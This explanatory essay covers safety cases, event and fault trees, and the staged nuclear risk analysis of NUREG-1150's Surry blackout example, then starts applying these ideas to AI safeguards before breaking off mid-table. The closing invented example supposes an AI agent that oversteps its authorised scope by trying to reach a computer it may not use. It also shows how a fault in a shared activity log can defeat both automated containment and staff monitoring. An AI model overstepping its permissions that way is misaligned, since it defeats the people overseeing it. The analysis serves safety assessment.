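# Dividing AI safety cases into stages and consequence classes when failures cascade

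## What safety cases, event trees and fault trees are

A safety case is a step-by-step argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. Companies in nuclear power, rail and petrochemicals write safety cases for regulators, who must approve them before granting a licence to build or operate. The practice began in Britain, and *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates its formal introduction to the UK nuclear industry in 1965. Event trees and fault trees are diagrams that engineers draw to work out how an accident could unfold and how often it might happen. The results can serve as evidence in a safety case.

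Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have taken up safety cases. Feakins and colleagues find the idea in the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and in the Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities and the International AI Safety Report. Developers are interested because testing may not always be enough to show that a model is safe. As long as a model cannot do something dangerous, its developer only has to run tests that show this. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that began researching safety cases in 2024, argued that much more capable models may need other kinds of argument and evidence.

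### The parts of a safety case

Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, list four components: objectives, arguments, evidence and scope.

The objectives define "safe enough". In one example from Buhl and colleagues, a system poses unacceptable risk if its probability of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is one in ten million per year or higher. An objective can also be a comparison, such as the common requirement that a self-driving car be at least as safe as a human driver.

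The arguments break the objective into smaller claims that together imply it, and give reasons why the evidence is good enough to support those claims. In its guide for inspectors, *Safety cases* (2026), Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) gives the typical claim that the fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier to the release of fission products, both in normal operation and in the faults that the designers anticipate. Evidence for such a claim might be calculations, experiments or operating records.

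The scope states the conditions under which the safety case holds. For an AI model, these include who has access to it, which safeguards are running and how much the model may change. Buhl and colleagues' sketch of an AI safety case allows for one year of expected improvement in prompting and surrounding software. Once improvement exceeds that allowance, the developer has to write a new case.

The developer or operator writes the case. A separate team in the same company or an outside body then reviews it, and a board or a regulator makes the decision. Sometimes a regulator both reviews the case and makes the decision. Under ONR's guidance, the company that runs the plant remains legally responsible for having an adequate case, even where contractors did the analysis. The company also bears the burden of proof, since the reviewer should treat the system as unsafe until the argument convinces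 them otherwise.

Critics say that safety cases can create a false sense of assurance. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge this criticism and concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for a case used only to rubber-stamp a decision. To avoid this, they recommend basing the case on a proper assessment of hazards and risks from the start of development, which requires a definition of risk.

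### Risk as a list of scenarios

For Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, a risk analysis answers three questions. What can happen? How likely is it? If it does happen, what are the consequences? Each possible accident gets a triplet: a scenario s, its probability p and the damage x that follows. The risk is the complete list of triplets:

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

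This differs from multiplying probability by consequence, which Kaplan and Garrick think is misleading. An accident that kills one person about once a century and one that kills a thousand people about once in 100,000 years both average 0.01 deaths per year, yet hardly anyone would call them the same risk. Keeping the whole list preserves the difference. An analyst can also sort the list by damage and add up the probabilities, starting from the worst scenario. This gives a curve showing, for each level of damage, the probability of that much or more. The AI threshold above (1,000 deaths, one in ten million per year) sets a limit at one point on such a curve.

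Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American study of nuclear accidents, objected that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. Kaplan and Garrick accept this and add a row to the list for "other" scenarios. They estimate its probability from the fact that no such accident has happened yet, using Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. This works better for a mature industry than for a new one, which has few years of operation to use as evidence.

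### An event tree for a fire

An event tree is a diagram that runs forward from an initiating event, the first disturbance in an accident sequence, and branches on whether each barrier works or fails. Rausand's *Event Tree Analysis* gives an industrial example adapted from an international standard. An explosion happens at a plant about once in a hundred years, and four explosions in five start a fire, so there are 0.008 fires per year, or one in 125 years. The plant has two barriers, a sprinkler system that fails in 1 fire in 100 and an alarm that fails in 1 fire in 1,000.

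Rausand starts his tree at the explosion, in line with his advice to begin at the first significant deviation from normal. Starting at the fire removes one branch and leaves a tree with four end states:

| Sprinkler | Alarm | End state | Calculation | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Sounds | Controlled fire, with alarm | 0.008 × 0.99 × 0.999 | 0.0079 |
| Works | Silent | Controlled fire, no alarm | 0.008 × 0.99 × 0.001 | 0.0000079 |
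| Fails | Sounds | Uncontrolled fire, with alarm | 0.008 × 0.01 × 0.999 | 0.00008 |
| Fails | Silent | Uncontrolled fire, no alarm | 0.008 × 0.01 × 0.001 | 0.00000008 |

The numbers in the last column are frequencies, meaning how many times each end state is expected to occur per year. The worst end state has a frequency of one in 12.5 million years, or about one such fire a year among 12.5 million similar plants. To get the frequency of any uncontrolled fire, the analyst adds the two rows in which the sprinkler fails and gets roughly one in 12,500 years. A lecture from Politecnico di Milano (2026) gives the general rule, which is to multiply along each branch and then add up the branches that end in failure.

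The numbers on the branches are conditional probabilities. A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another has happened. The sprinkler's 0.01 is its chance of failing given that there is a fire, which may well differ from its chance of failing a routine test on a quiet morning. The alarm's number depends on everything before it in the tree, including what the sprinkler did. With a vertical bar for "given that", the worst end state works out as:

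frequency = (fires per year) × P(sprinkler fails | fire) × P(alarm silent | fire and sprinkler fails)

Rausand's example assumes that the alarm fails with probability 0.001 whether or not the sprinkler worked. If both instead depended on one power supply that a fire can cut, the alarm might fail in 1 in 10 of the fires in which the sprinkler fails. The worst end state would then have a frequency of 0.000008 per year, a hundred times higher than in the example, although the tree would look the same. Rausand lists among the method's weaknesses that analysts can easily overlook subtle dependencies between systems.

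An event tree can leave out some branches. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Glossary of Risk-Related Terms in Support of Risk-Informed Decisionmaking* (2013) explains event trees with a parachute jump. The jump is the initiating event, and the main and reserve parachutes are the barriers. The tree has three end states rather than four because whether the reserve works doesn't matter once the main parachute opens.

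### A fault tree for the sprinkler

Real plants haven't had thousands of fires in which to count sprinkler failures. To estimate the sprinkler's 0.01 chance of failure, engineers instead break the sprinkler down on paper into parts that do have failure records. They draw a fault tree, a diagram that works backward from one failure to the combinations of smaller failures that would cause it. According to Rausand (2005), Bell Telephone Laboratories first used the technique in 1962, in a safety analysis of the launch control system for the Minuteman missile, and the Reactor Safety Study later extended it.

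Here is a small fault tree for the sprinkler, with illustrative numbers:

- **Sprinkler fails** (OR gate: either of the following is enough)
  - Nozzles blocked: 0.0075
  - No pump delivers water (AND gate: both of the following must happen)
    - Pump A fails: 0.05
    - Pump B fails: 0.05

The analyst works from the bottom of the fault tree upward. If the pumps fail independently, both fail with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. At the OR gate, the analyst adds the probabilities of the two inputs and subtracts their overlap, so that cases in which both occur aren't counted twice. This gives 0.0075 + 0.0025 − (0.0075 × 0.0025) ≈ 0.01, the probability used in the event tree. A second fault tree would give the corresponding probability for the alarm.

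A reactor study combines the two diagrams in the same way but uses far more of each. Every barrier in the event tree is the starting point of a fault tree. According to NRC's *Fault tree* entry, each fault tree continues down to parts and operator actions for which failure data exist. Because the branch probability is conditional, those data have to suit the conditions of the accident. For example, a pump's record in routine tests may be a poor guide to how it runs in a burning building.

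Fault trees also identify minimal cut sets, which can be more useful than the final probability. A cut set is a combination of basic failures that is enough to cause the failure under study, and it is minimal if every failure in it is needed. The sprinkler's two minimal cut sets are the blocked nozzles alone and the failure of both pumps together. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* calls a minimal cut set with a single member a single point of failure. The blocked nozzles account for about three quarters of the sprinkler's failure probability. Adding a third pump with the same failure rate would reduce that probability only from 0.01 to about 0.0076, so cleaning the nozzles is probably the better use of the money.

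A single cut set can also defeat more than one barrier. To study the worst end state, an analyst can join the fault trees for the sprinkler and the alarm under one AND gate and look for combinations of events that defeat both. If losing the power supply would disable both, "power supply lost" is a cut set with one member, and the plant in effect has one barrier, although the diagram shows two. An analyst who instead calculates a failure probability from each tree separately and multiplies the two will miss this shared cause.

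### Two questions about dividing the analysis

A complete analysis of the fire would also cover what happens to the people in the building, and could become very large. Dividing the analysis is the obvious way to keep it manageable. One team studies the barriers and passes on an end state, such as "uncontrolled fire, no alarm", and its frequency. A second team starts from that description and works out how many people die.

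The first question is whether a safety case can be divided into stages that different people analyse separately. A stage here is a part of the accident sequence, not a phase in the life of the plant or the model. In the fire example, the answer depends on whether the second team needs to know why the sprinkler failed. Perhaps it does not if the nozzles were blocked. But if the fire cut the power, the emergency lighting and the lifts may have failed too, in which case more people will die. The second team could not tell this from the description "uncontrolled fire, no alarm".

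Authorities on safety cases differ on dividing them. ONR allows a company to break up a case by facility or activity, provided that the scope of each part and the interfaces between them are clear. Feakins and colleagues, however, criticise a proposal for a separate safety case covering only the pretraining of an AI model, because it would split a process whose steps are interrelated. They are writing about phases of development, but their concern also applies to stages of an accident, because the connections between two parts can go unexamined when nobody is responsible for analysing both.

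The second question is whether analysts can sort outcomes into a few classes before they calculate harm. To some extent they always do. Kaplan and Garrick point out that a scenario such as "pipe break" is a category that includes breaks of many kinds and sizes, each doing slightly different damage. The fire tree likewise has a single row for all uncontrolled fires without an alarm, whether the building was full or empty. Rausand notes that many event trees stop short of the final consequences because the full tree would be impractically large. He instead gives each end state a distribution of possible results, with probabilities for no deaths, one or two, three to five, and so on up to more than twenty. This is reasonable if the fires in one row are alike in the ways that determine how many people die. Otherwise, the distribution averages over quite different accidents and will mislead anyone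 who applies it to a particular one.

Nuclear engineers have had to answer both questions in practice, because their assessments have three levels. The first runs from the initial fault to core damage, the second from core damage to a release of radioactive material, and the third from the release to harm.

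## How nuclear safety assessment divides an accident into stages

Probabilistic safety assessment (PSA), which Americans call probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), models accident sequences, their frequencies and their consequences. It has three levels. Level 2 ends with a release from the containment, the reinforced building around the reactor. Level 3 covers the resulting harm, which includes contaminated land as well as deaths and illness.

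The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Development and Application of Level 2 Probabilistic Safety Assessment* (2025) is the international guide to the middle level. Analysts who follow it sort accidents at least twice. At the end of Level 1, they group the sequences that damage the core into plant damage states, by the plant conditions that determine what happens next. At the end of Level 2, they group the remaining sequences into release categories, whose members would release similar material at similar times. They sometimes condense the release categories further before Level 3.

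These groups have names that also apply outside nuclear power. A plant damage state is an interface state, the description of the situation that one stage passes to the next. A release category is a consequence class, a group of accident outcomes that are treated the same way in the harm model, the last stage of the analysis.

According to the IAEA, operators have Level 1 and Level 2 studies of some kind for almost every plant running or under construction, but Level 3 studies exist for only some plants in some countries. For most reactors, then, the analysis stops at the release and nobody calculates deaths. In the United States, however, the NRC notes that companies using the newer Licensing Modernization Project framework must carry out a Level 3 analysis.

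### From the Reactor Safety Study to NUREG-1150

By March 1972 the US Atomic Energy Commission had recruited Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probabilities and consequences of a major reactor accident. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) calls the task "mind-boggling" because a modern reactor has thousands of safety components.

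Rasmussen's team finished NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400) in 1975. The study has separate appendices for failure data, accident sequences, the physics of a meltdown, the release of radioactivity and the consequences. The team also sorted releases into categories before calculating harm. *Releases from Containment* (1975), a section of the appendix on consequences, lists nine categories for pressurised-water reactors and five for boiling-water reactors, the two main American designs.

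The study put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In 1978 a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty in its probabilities. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary, but the method remained in use. Two months later, a small loss of coolant and a poor human response led to a partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. The study had drawn attention to both kinds of failure, so the method's reputation improved considerably.

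NRC's *Severe Accident Risks* (1990), usually called NUREG-1150, applied a fuller version of the method to five American plants. It split Level 2 in two, which makes four analyses in all:

| Level | Analysis in NUREG-1150 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Accident frequency | Plant damage states, each with a frequency |
| 2 | Accident progression | Groups of similar accidents called accident progression bins, each with a probability given the plant damage state |
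| 2 | Source term | The amount, timing and height of each release |
| 3 | Consequence | Deaths, injuries, radiation doses and costs |

### A blackout at Surry

The NRC's *An Example Risk Calculation*, an appendix to NUREG-1150, follows one accident through all four analyses. The accident is a station blackout at Unit 1 of Surry, a plant in Virginia with two pressurised-water reactors. In a station blackout, a reactor has no power from the grid or its emergency diesel generators. This blackout is called "fast" because the last working cooling system fails early.

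The accident starts when the grid supply fails and the reactor shuts down. The shutdown stops the chain reaction, but the fuel keeps producing heat. Pumps remove this heat by feeding water to the steam generators, where it boils off. Surry has three pumping lines. Two have electric motors, so they cannot run in a blackout. The third runs on steam and starts normally.

Then a relief valve on the steam side sticks open, and the pump has to replace the escaping water at 1,000 to 1,500 gallons a minute. Its 100,000-gallon tank runs dry in 1 to 1.5 hours. A backup tank holds another 300,000 gallons, but the operators have to open a valve by hand to use it, and in this accident they fail to. Now nothing removes heat from the reactor. The water around the core heats up and escapes through pressure relief valves until the top of the fuel is uncovered. Level 1 ends and Level 2 begins at that moment,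 shortly before the core starts to degrade.

As a cut set, this accident has nine members:

| Event | Value | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Grid power fails (times per year) | 0.0994 | 0.0994 |
| Diesel 1 fails to start | 0.0133 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| Diesel 2 starts and supplies Unit 2 | 0.966 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ |
| Diesel 3 fails to start | 0.0133 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Grid power stays off for an hour | 0.44 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
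| Nobody gets a diesel running within an hour | 0.90 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Relief valves on the reactor close properly | 0.973 | 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Relief valve on the steam side sticks open | 0.0675 | 4.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Operators fail to open the valve to the backup tank | 0.0762 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ |

The product is 3.4 × 10⁻⁸ per year, or about once in 30 million years. These values come from "Observation 4", one of 200 runs of the whole calculation, each with different inputs.

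Two of the nine events are successes. Diesel 2 works, and the reactor relief valve does not stick open. Diesel 2 can supply only Unit 2, while Diesel 3 can supply either unit. If Diesel 2 had failed, the analysts would have assigned Diesel 3 to Unit 2. Unit 1 would then have lost power whether or not Diesel 3 started, so that case is a different cut set. If the relief valve had stuck open, it would have let water out continuously, which would belong to a different accident sequence.

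Some of the values come from good records. Between 1980 and 1988 Surry's staff tried to start the diesels 484 times and failed 19 times. The analysts left out eight of the failures because they happened during maintenance, and the remaining 11 give an average failure probability of about 0.022. Observation 4 uses a somewhat lower value. Other values need more judgment, such as the operators' 0.0762, which comes from a standard method for estimating human error, applied to people following a well-designed procedure under moderate stress.

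The values are also conditional on what has already happened. In most versions of this sequence, the steam-driven pump fails sooner, and grid power has to return within half an hour to save the core. Here the tank keeps the pump running for about an hour, so the analysts use the probability that grid power stays off for an hour.

### From 216 cut sets to one label

This cut set is the most frequent of the 216 that make up an accident sequence NRC labels T1S-QS-L. All 216 involve the same system failures: a blackout, a steam-side valve that sticks open and a loss of feedwater. They differ in details such as whether Diesel 1 fails to start or is out of service for maintenance. NRC reasons that analysts need to know exactly why the diesel is unavailable in order to calculate the probability, but that the reason rarely affects how the accident develops once the fuel is uncovered. Together, the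 216 have a frequency of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ per year in Observation 4, and the most frequent one contributes about 14% of that.

The next step groups whole sequences into plant damage states. T1S-QS-L and two other sequences make up the state labelled TRRR-RSR. The state's average frequency over all 200 runs is 4.8 × 10⁻⁶ per year, or about once in 210,000 years, and T1S-QS-L accounts for roughly three quarters of that. In Observation 4, the state's frequency is 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ per year, which happens to be exactly a tenth of the average.

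Each letter in the label describes the plant at the moment when the water falls below the top of the fuel:

| Letter | Meaning |
|---|---|
| T | The reactor's cooling circuit is intact |
| R | Emergency core cooling is recoverable |
| R | Heat removal from the containment is recoverable |
| R | AC power is recoverable from the grid |
| R | The water in the refuelling tank has not gone into the containment, but pumps can inject it if power returns |
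| S | The steam-driven feedwater pump failed at or shortly after the start, and the electric ones are recoverable |
| R | Cooling for the seals of the reactor coolant pumps is recoverable |

"Recoverable" means that a system is not working but can work once AC power returns. All five Rs therefore depend on electric power, as does half of the S.

The label needs this much detail because losing power stops two systems. One is the electric pumps that would cool the core, and their loss is how the accident reaches Level 2. The other is the containment sprays, which would cool the containment and wash radioactive particles out of its air. If the label were only "core damage", the Level 2 analysts might take the probability that the sprays fail from routine tests, in which sprays usually start, even though they cannot start in a blackout. This would be the same error as multiplying the sprinkler's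 and the alarm's failure probabilities in the fire example when both depend on one power supply.

Labeling the sprays as failed would be wrong in the other direction, because power returns before the reactor vessel fails in more than half of these accidents, and the sprays can then run. The label "recoverable" lets the Level 2 analysts make the sprays, the emergency pumps and the seal cooling all depend on a single question about when power comes back.

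The Level 2 analysts decide what the label has to cover, because they know what information their model needs. The Level 1 analysts then examine every cut set and assign it to a state. According to NRC, they often have to go back through the event trees and fault trees to do this, because Level 1 might otherwise leave out details that don't affect the frequency of core damage, such as the state of the sprays. IAEA describes the same gap in current practice and suggests extended event trees as one way to fill it. The two teams can therefore work separately on Surry, but only after they have agreed on the label, which means extra work for the Level 1 team.

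Even a careful label loses some detail about the sequences it covers. One of the three sequences in TRRR-RSR has a reactor relief valve stuck open, which doesn't fit well with the letter T, meaning an intact cooling circuit. That sequence is much less probable than the other two, so the mismatch probably has little effect on the total, but it would matter to anyone who used the label to study stuck valves.

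For accidents that start inside the plant, Surry had 25 plant damage states with frequencies above the cutoff of once in ten million years. The analysts sorted these into seven groups. One group is for fast blackouts and contains only TRRR-RSR, and another is for slow blackouts.

### Through the accident progression event tree

Level 2 starts from the label and runs through another event tree, much larger than the one in Level 1. This tree has 71 questions and so many paths that only a computer can evaluate it. Some answers follow from the label, such as whether the cooling circuit is intact and whether the sprays would restart if power returned. Expert panels supplied probabilities for many of the others.

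The outcome depends partly on whether power returns before the molten core breaks through the reactor vessel. For this state, the relevant period runs from half an hour to two hours after the grid fails. In Observation 4, the probability of recovery in that period is 0.614. If power returns, pumps can put water on the core and the vessel will probably survive. The most likely result in Observation 4, with a probability of 0.55, is that neither the vessel nor the containment fails.

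NRC wanted an example with a release, so it follows the less likely branch, in which power stays off. The seals on the coolant pumps overheat and leak. The leak lowers the pressure in the cooling circuit, ruling out a burst steam generator tube, which would let radioactive material bypass the containment. The vessel then fails and ejects more than half of the core. Pressure in the containment rises from 26 to 82.8 pounds per square inch (psi), well below the 163.1 psi at which the containment would fail in this run.

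Power returns after the vessel has failed (probability 0.927), and the sprays start. They wash particles out of the air, but they also condense the steam that had been keeping hydrogen from burning. The hydrogen ignites and the pressure reaches 100.2 psi. The containment holds again, though the return of power might have caused a weaker one to fail. An event tree that treated the sprays only as a barrier would leave out this possibility.

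The blackout also left the sprays without power when the vessel failed, so the cavity beneath it was dry, and the debris there heated up into a mass that water added later could not cool. The debris melts into the ten-foot-thick concrete floor. The analysts put the chance of it melting all the way through at only 5%, and the example takes this branch too.

Four branches almost entirely determine the path's probability: power fails to return early (0.386), the reactor's relief valves keep working during the meltdown (0.947), power returns later (0.927) and the floor melts through (0.05). The product of these probabilities is 0.017. Almost every other branch has a probability at or near 1 in Observation 4.

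The path ends in accident progression bin GFA-CAC-ABA-DA. A bin holds all the paths that are alike in the features relevant to a release, and each of its eleven letters records one feature. The opening G means that the containment fails in the final period, a day or more after the start, and the F after it means that the sprays ran only late. The following A covers the dry cavity. So the second and third letters still reflect the power failure, although the label no longer mentions power. To get the frequency of this bin, the analysts multiply the frequency of the plant damage state by the bin's conditional probability:

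4.8 × 10⁻⁷ × 0.017 ≈ 8.1 × 10⁻⁹ per year

### From the bin to a risk figure

The computer program that calculates releases makes fewer distinctions than the event tree. It treats a melted floor like a late leak, for example, so the analysts relabel the bin FFA-CAC-ABA-CA. Some slow blackouts end in the same bin and add 2.4 × 10⁻⁸ per year to its frequency, for a total of 3.2 × 10⁻⁸. Slow blackouts make up about three quarters of the accidents in the bin, and from here on the analysis treats them the same as the fast ones.

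The release calculation is itself a chain of fractions. Take the iodine that leaves the fuel before the vessel fails. In Observation 4, 98% of the core's iodine leaves the fuel in that period and 86% of this reaches the containment. By the time the containment fails, natural settling would leave about a millionth of it in the air, and the sprays reduce that by a further factor of 34:

0.98 × 0.86 × 0.000001 ÷ 34 ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ of the core's iodine

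Hardly any iodine escapes by this route. Much more escapes because iodine dissolved in water inside the containment slowly turns into gas, which the sprays cannot remove. This brings the total to 0.44% of the core's iodine. All of the xenon and krypton also escapes, but less than a millionth of the caesium does. The release begins 36 hours after the accident starts, about 30 hours after the warning to evacuate.

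The NRC concedes that the iodine figure may be too high. Gas from a melted floor would have to seep through wet soil, which could trap some of the iodine, but the calculation leaves this out. The analysts once treated floor failures separately but found it very hard to estimate how much smaller their releases would be. They chose the simpler and more pessimistic treatment because these accidents contribute little to the total risk.

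Before Level 3, the analysts sort this release and thousands of others into 52 groups. The harm model simulates the average release for the group under more than 2,000 combinations of wind direction and weather, using the actual population around Surry. It assumes that 99.5% of the people told to evacuate do so. The result is an average of 113 deaths from cancer and no early deaths from radiation. The chance of exceeding 100 cancer deaths is only about one in ten, so a few combinations of wind and weather must be far worse than the rest.

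Multiplying the bin's frequency by the average number of deaths gives its contribution to the risk:

3.2 × 10⁻⁸ × 113 ≈ 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ cancer deaths per year

The contributions of all the bins in Observation 4 add up to 5.0 × 10⁻³ cancer deaths per reactor per year, or one death for every 200 years of operation. The example bin contributes less than a thousandth of this. Most of the risk at Surry comes from accidents in which radioactive material has a fairly direct path from the reactor to the outside air, such as a burst steam generator tube. Each analysis produces a table of conditional probabilities, and multiplying the tables links every initiating event to harm in the same way.

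### Why NRC ran the calculation 200 times

A probability of 0.0133 that a diesel fails to start describes chance, since the diesel starts on some attempts and not on others. The number itself is also uncertain, and the true value could plausibly be two or three times higher. Many of the inputs to Level 2 are far less certain, because they describe conditions that no reactor has ever been in. The Lewis group's complaint about the Reactor Safety Study concerned this uncertainty in the numbers themselves.

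The seals on the coolant pumps are an example. Westinghouse reactors of Surry's type had lost seal cooling six times, always for less than an hour, and no seal had failed as a result. Despite tests and analyses, the parties could not agree on a model, so the NRC convened three experts. Two thought the rubber rings in the seals would almost certainly fail within two hours. The third thought the rings would degrade slowly, and gave a probability of failure of no more than 0.15 for the first set of rings and 0.50 for the second. Weighting the three experts equally produced a 71% probability that the seals would fail.

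The analysts made the seals fail with certainty in 142 of the 200 runs and hold with certainty in the other 58, rather than entering 0.71 in the event tree as an ordinary branch probability. They did this because the disagreement was about how the material behaves. If the pessimists are right, the seals will fail nearly every time.

Each of the 200 runs uses one set of values for the uncertain inputs throughout the accident frequency, accident progression and source term analyses. The analysts chose these sets by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's range into equally probable intervals and ensures that the runs cover all of them.

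Keeping the values together matters because multiplying averages gives the wrong result when two numbers are uncertain for the same reason. The two failed diesels in the cut set are similar machines, so the analysts give them the same failure probability in each run. Suppose this probability is equally likely to be 0.01 or 0.03. Its average is 0.02, and 0.02 × 0.02 is 0.0004. But the probability that both diesels fail is either 0.0001 or 0.0009, which average 0.0005. An analyst who passed on only the averages would underestimate the probability by 20%, even if the failures themselves were independent. Diesel failures from a shared cause need separate formulas.

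Sampled values also need to be consistent across stages. The fraction of the zirconium fuel cladding that oxidises affects how hot the gases leaving the core are and how much hydrogen is available to burn. NRC therefore links the sampled value for oxidation to the probability that hot gas bursts a pipe, so runs with heavy oxidation tend to have a high chance of a burst. If two teams had chosen these values separately, many runs would have described physically unlikely accidents.

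The 200 figures for cancer risk range from 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ to 7.5 × 10⁻² deaths per year, almost a thousandfold difference. Observation 4 is near the 75th percentile. NRC chose it as the example because it was the median run for early deaths with everyone evacuated.

A spread like this makes any single figure hard to interpret, including the average. In the results for early deaths, the average frequency of accidents that kill more than about 150 people is higher than the frequency in 95% of the runs. Fewer than ten of the 200 runs determine that average, but someone who saw only the average might wrongly think it was typical.

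The 200 runs also leave out uncertainty about the harm that releases do. Every run uses the same number of deaths for each class of release. The harm model varies the weather, but its assumptions about how radiation spreads and causes cancer are the same in every run. The thousandfold spread therefore reflects only uncertainty about how often releases happen and how large they are.

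## When stage probabilities can be multiplied

The Surry analysts gave each stage its own table of conditional probabilities and multiplied the tables together. The accuracy of the result depends on how well the probabilities in each later table fit the accidents that arrive from the stage before. That fit depends on what the interface state records about those accidents.

### An event tree as a matrix

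In *Matrix Theory Formalism for Event Tree Analysis*, Kaplan (1982) pointed out that an event tree amounts to a table of probabilities for getting from "entry states" to "exit states", which mathematicians call a transition matrix. It has a row for each state in which an accident can enter the tree and a column for each state in which it can leave. Each row adds up to 1 because every accident that enters the tree must leave it in one of the exit states.

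The fire tree had one entry state, so its matrix has one row. Suppose, though, that 1 fire in 100 cuts the power supply and that the sprinkler and the alarm both need power. The tree then has two entry states:

| | Controlled, alarm | Controlled, no alarm | Uncontrolled, alarm | Uncontrolled, no alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fire, power on | 0.98901 | 0.00099 | 0.00999 | 0.00001 |
| Fire, power cut | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

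The 0.008 fires per year split into 0.00792 with the power on and 0.00008 with the power cut. To get the frequency of an exit state, the analyst multiplies each of these by the number in the relevant column and adds the results. For the worst exit state:

0.00792 × 0.00001 + 0.00008 × 1 ≈ 0.00008 per year

This is a thousand times the frequency in the original tree, and nearly all of it comes from the second row.

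The last step is to add a column with the average harm for each exit state. With illustrative averages of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 3 deaths, multiplying each by the frequency of its exit state and adding the results gives about 0.00028 deaths per year, or one death every 3,600 years.

A longer analysis has one matrix per stage, and the exit states of each matrix are the entry states of the next:

risk = f × M₁ × M₂ × … × Mₙ × c

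Here f is a row of initiating event frequencies, each M is the matrix for one stage, and c is the column of harms. *Evaluation of Severe Accident Risks* (Gorham, Breeding and colleagues, 1993), which documents the methods behind NUREG-1150, writes the whole reactor calculation in this form. Its three matrices lead from initiating events to plant damage states, then to accident progression bins, then to groups of similar releases. The last matrix contains only zeros and ones, since each bin belongs to exactly one group. Its c has several columns, one for each kind of harm.

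The product is the same whichever multiplication the analyst does first. Multiplying from the right gives M₂ × M₃ × c, the average harm that follows from each plant damage state. The analyst can combine that column with any new set of frequencies, so if the plant adds a diesel generator, only the Level 1 team has to redo its work. Multiplying from the left lets the analyst stop at the frequency of releases, without calculating any deaths.

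Engineers took up the idea quickly. By 1982, safety studies of the Zion and Indian Point nuclear plants had used matrices to organise their results and find the largest contributors to risk (Sancaktar, 1982, *An Illustration of Matrix Formulation for a Probabilistic Risk‐Assessment Study*).

### The condition for analysing stages separately

As in the fire tree, multiplying probabilities does not require the events to be independent. The result is exact as long as each probability is conditional on all the earlier events.

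A staged analysis cannot keep to this rule in full. The Level 2 team at Surry would have needed separate probabilities for every cut set, and one accident sequence alone had 216 of them. The interface state is a substitute for the full history. Let i stand for everything that happened before the interface, s for the interface state and h for a later outcome. Then it is always true that:

P(h | i) = the sum, over all s, of P(s | i) × P(h | s and i)

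The matrix product leaves out the last i. It uses P(h | s), one number for each interface state, however the accident got there. The two calculations agree for every possible history if:

P(h | s and i) = P(h | s)

This is conditional independence. Once the analyst knows the interface state, earlier events give no further information about later ones.

Stages can depend heavily on each other and still meet the condition. At Surry, one loss of power disabled both the core cooling and the containment sprays, but the label recorded that neither could run until power returned, so it captured the dependence between the stages where both teams could see it.

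The label "uncontrolled fire, no alarm" does not meet the condition, because a power cut can affect the number of deaths and the label does not record whether one occurred.

Gorham and colleagues therefore require the description of each outcome to include every condition that matters to the next stage. This requirement sometimes conflicted with how the Level 1 team had organised its results. When the cut sets in one accident sequence left the plant in different conditions, the analysts had to divide those cut sets between plant damage states.

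Their definition of a plant damage state requires only that the accidents in it present "similar" starting conditions to the next stage. A real interface state therefore meets the condition approximately, and someone has to judge whether the remaining differences are small enough to ignore.

### When states can be merged

Probability theory has a precise version of this problem. A Markov chain is a process in which the next state depends only on the present one. John Kemeny and Laurie Snell's textbook *Finite Markov Chains* (1960) gives the condition under which merging the states into groups still produces a Markov chain, whatever mixture of states the process starts from. They call a chain that meets this condition "lumpable".

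Take any two groups, A and B. Every state in A must have the same total probability of moving into B. In symbols, for any two states s and s′ in A:

the sum of P(s → t) over all t in B = the sum of P(s′ → t) over all t in B

Two damaged reactors can belong to the same group even if they would reach the "vessel failed" group by different routes, as long as their overall chances of reaching it are equal. The analyst then has to check whether reactors in "vessel failed" also have equal overall chances of reaching the next group, because the route they took may affect what happens next.

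An interface state is a group of this kind. If its members have different probabilities of moving on, the single number in the matrix is an average, weighted by how often each member occurs. The earlier stage determines those weights, so the later stage's matrix contains a hidden assumption about the earlier stage. That assumption can become false even if the later analysis doesn't change.

Meeting the condition takes work. In *Comparison of Event Tree, Fault Tree and Markov Methods*, James, Harris and Hall (1992) modelled hydrogen explosions in the containment of Sizewell B, a British reactor then under construction. In a Markov model, the next step depends only on the current state, so they had to include in each state whatever a later probability depended on. This made the states bulky and sometimes obscure. The Markov model took seven months to develop, including four on software. An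 event tree took four weeks and a fault tree took two, but the fault tree could not handle probabilities that depended on earlier events.

James and colleagues considered a large loss of coolant in which emergency core cooling fails early. Averaged over the three methods, a hydrogen explosion was almost ten times as likely to break the containment when its fans and sprays were running as when both had failed. Like the sprays at Surry, they remove steam that keeps hydrogen from igniting. As James and colleagues stress, the model covered only hydrogen explosions, so this is no reason to switch the sprays off. But a label that recorded the loss of coolant and left out the state of the fans and sprays would merge accidents whose probabilities of such a break differ by nearly a factor of ten.

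### An AI agent and a shared fault

The same problem can arise with two safeguards around an AI agent. In this invented example, an agent sometimes exceeds its authorised scope, perhaps by trying to reach a computer it has no permission to use. The first safeguard is containment, software that blocks the attempt. The second is response, staff who notice the problem and shut the agent down before it does damage. Both rely on the same activity log, which is missing some of the agent's actions in 10% of cases. K denotes this shared fault.

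| | K present (10% of cases) | K absent (90% of cases) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.059 |
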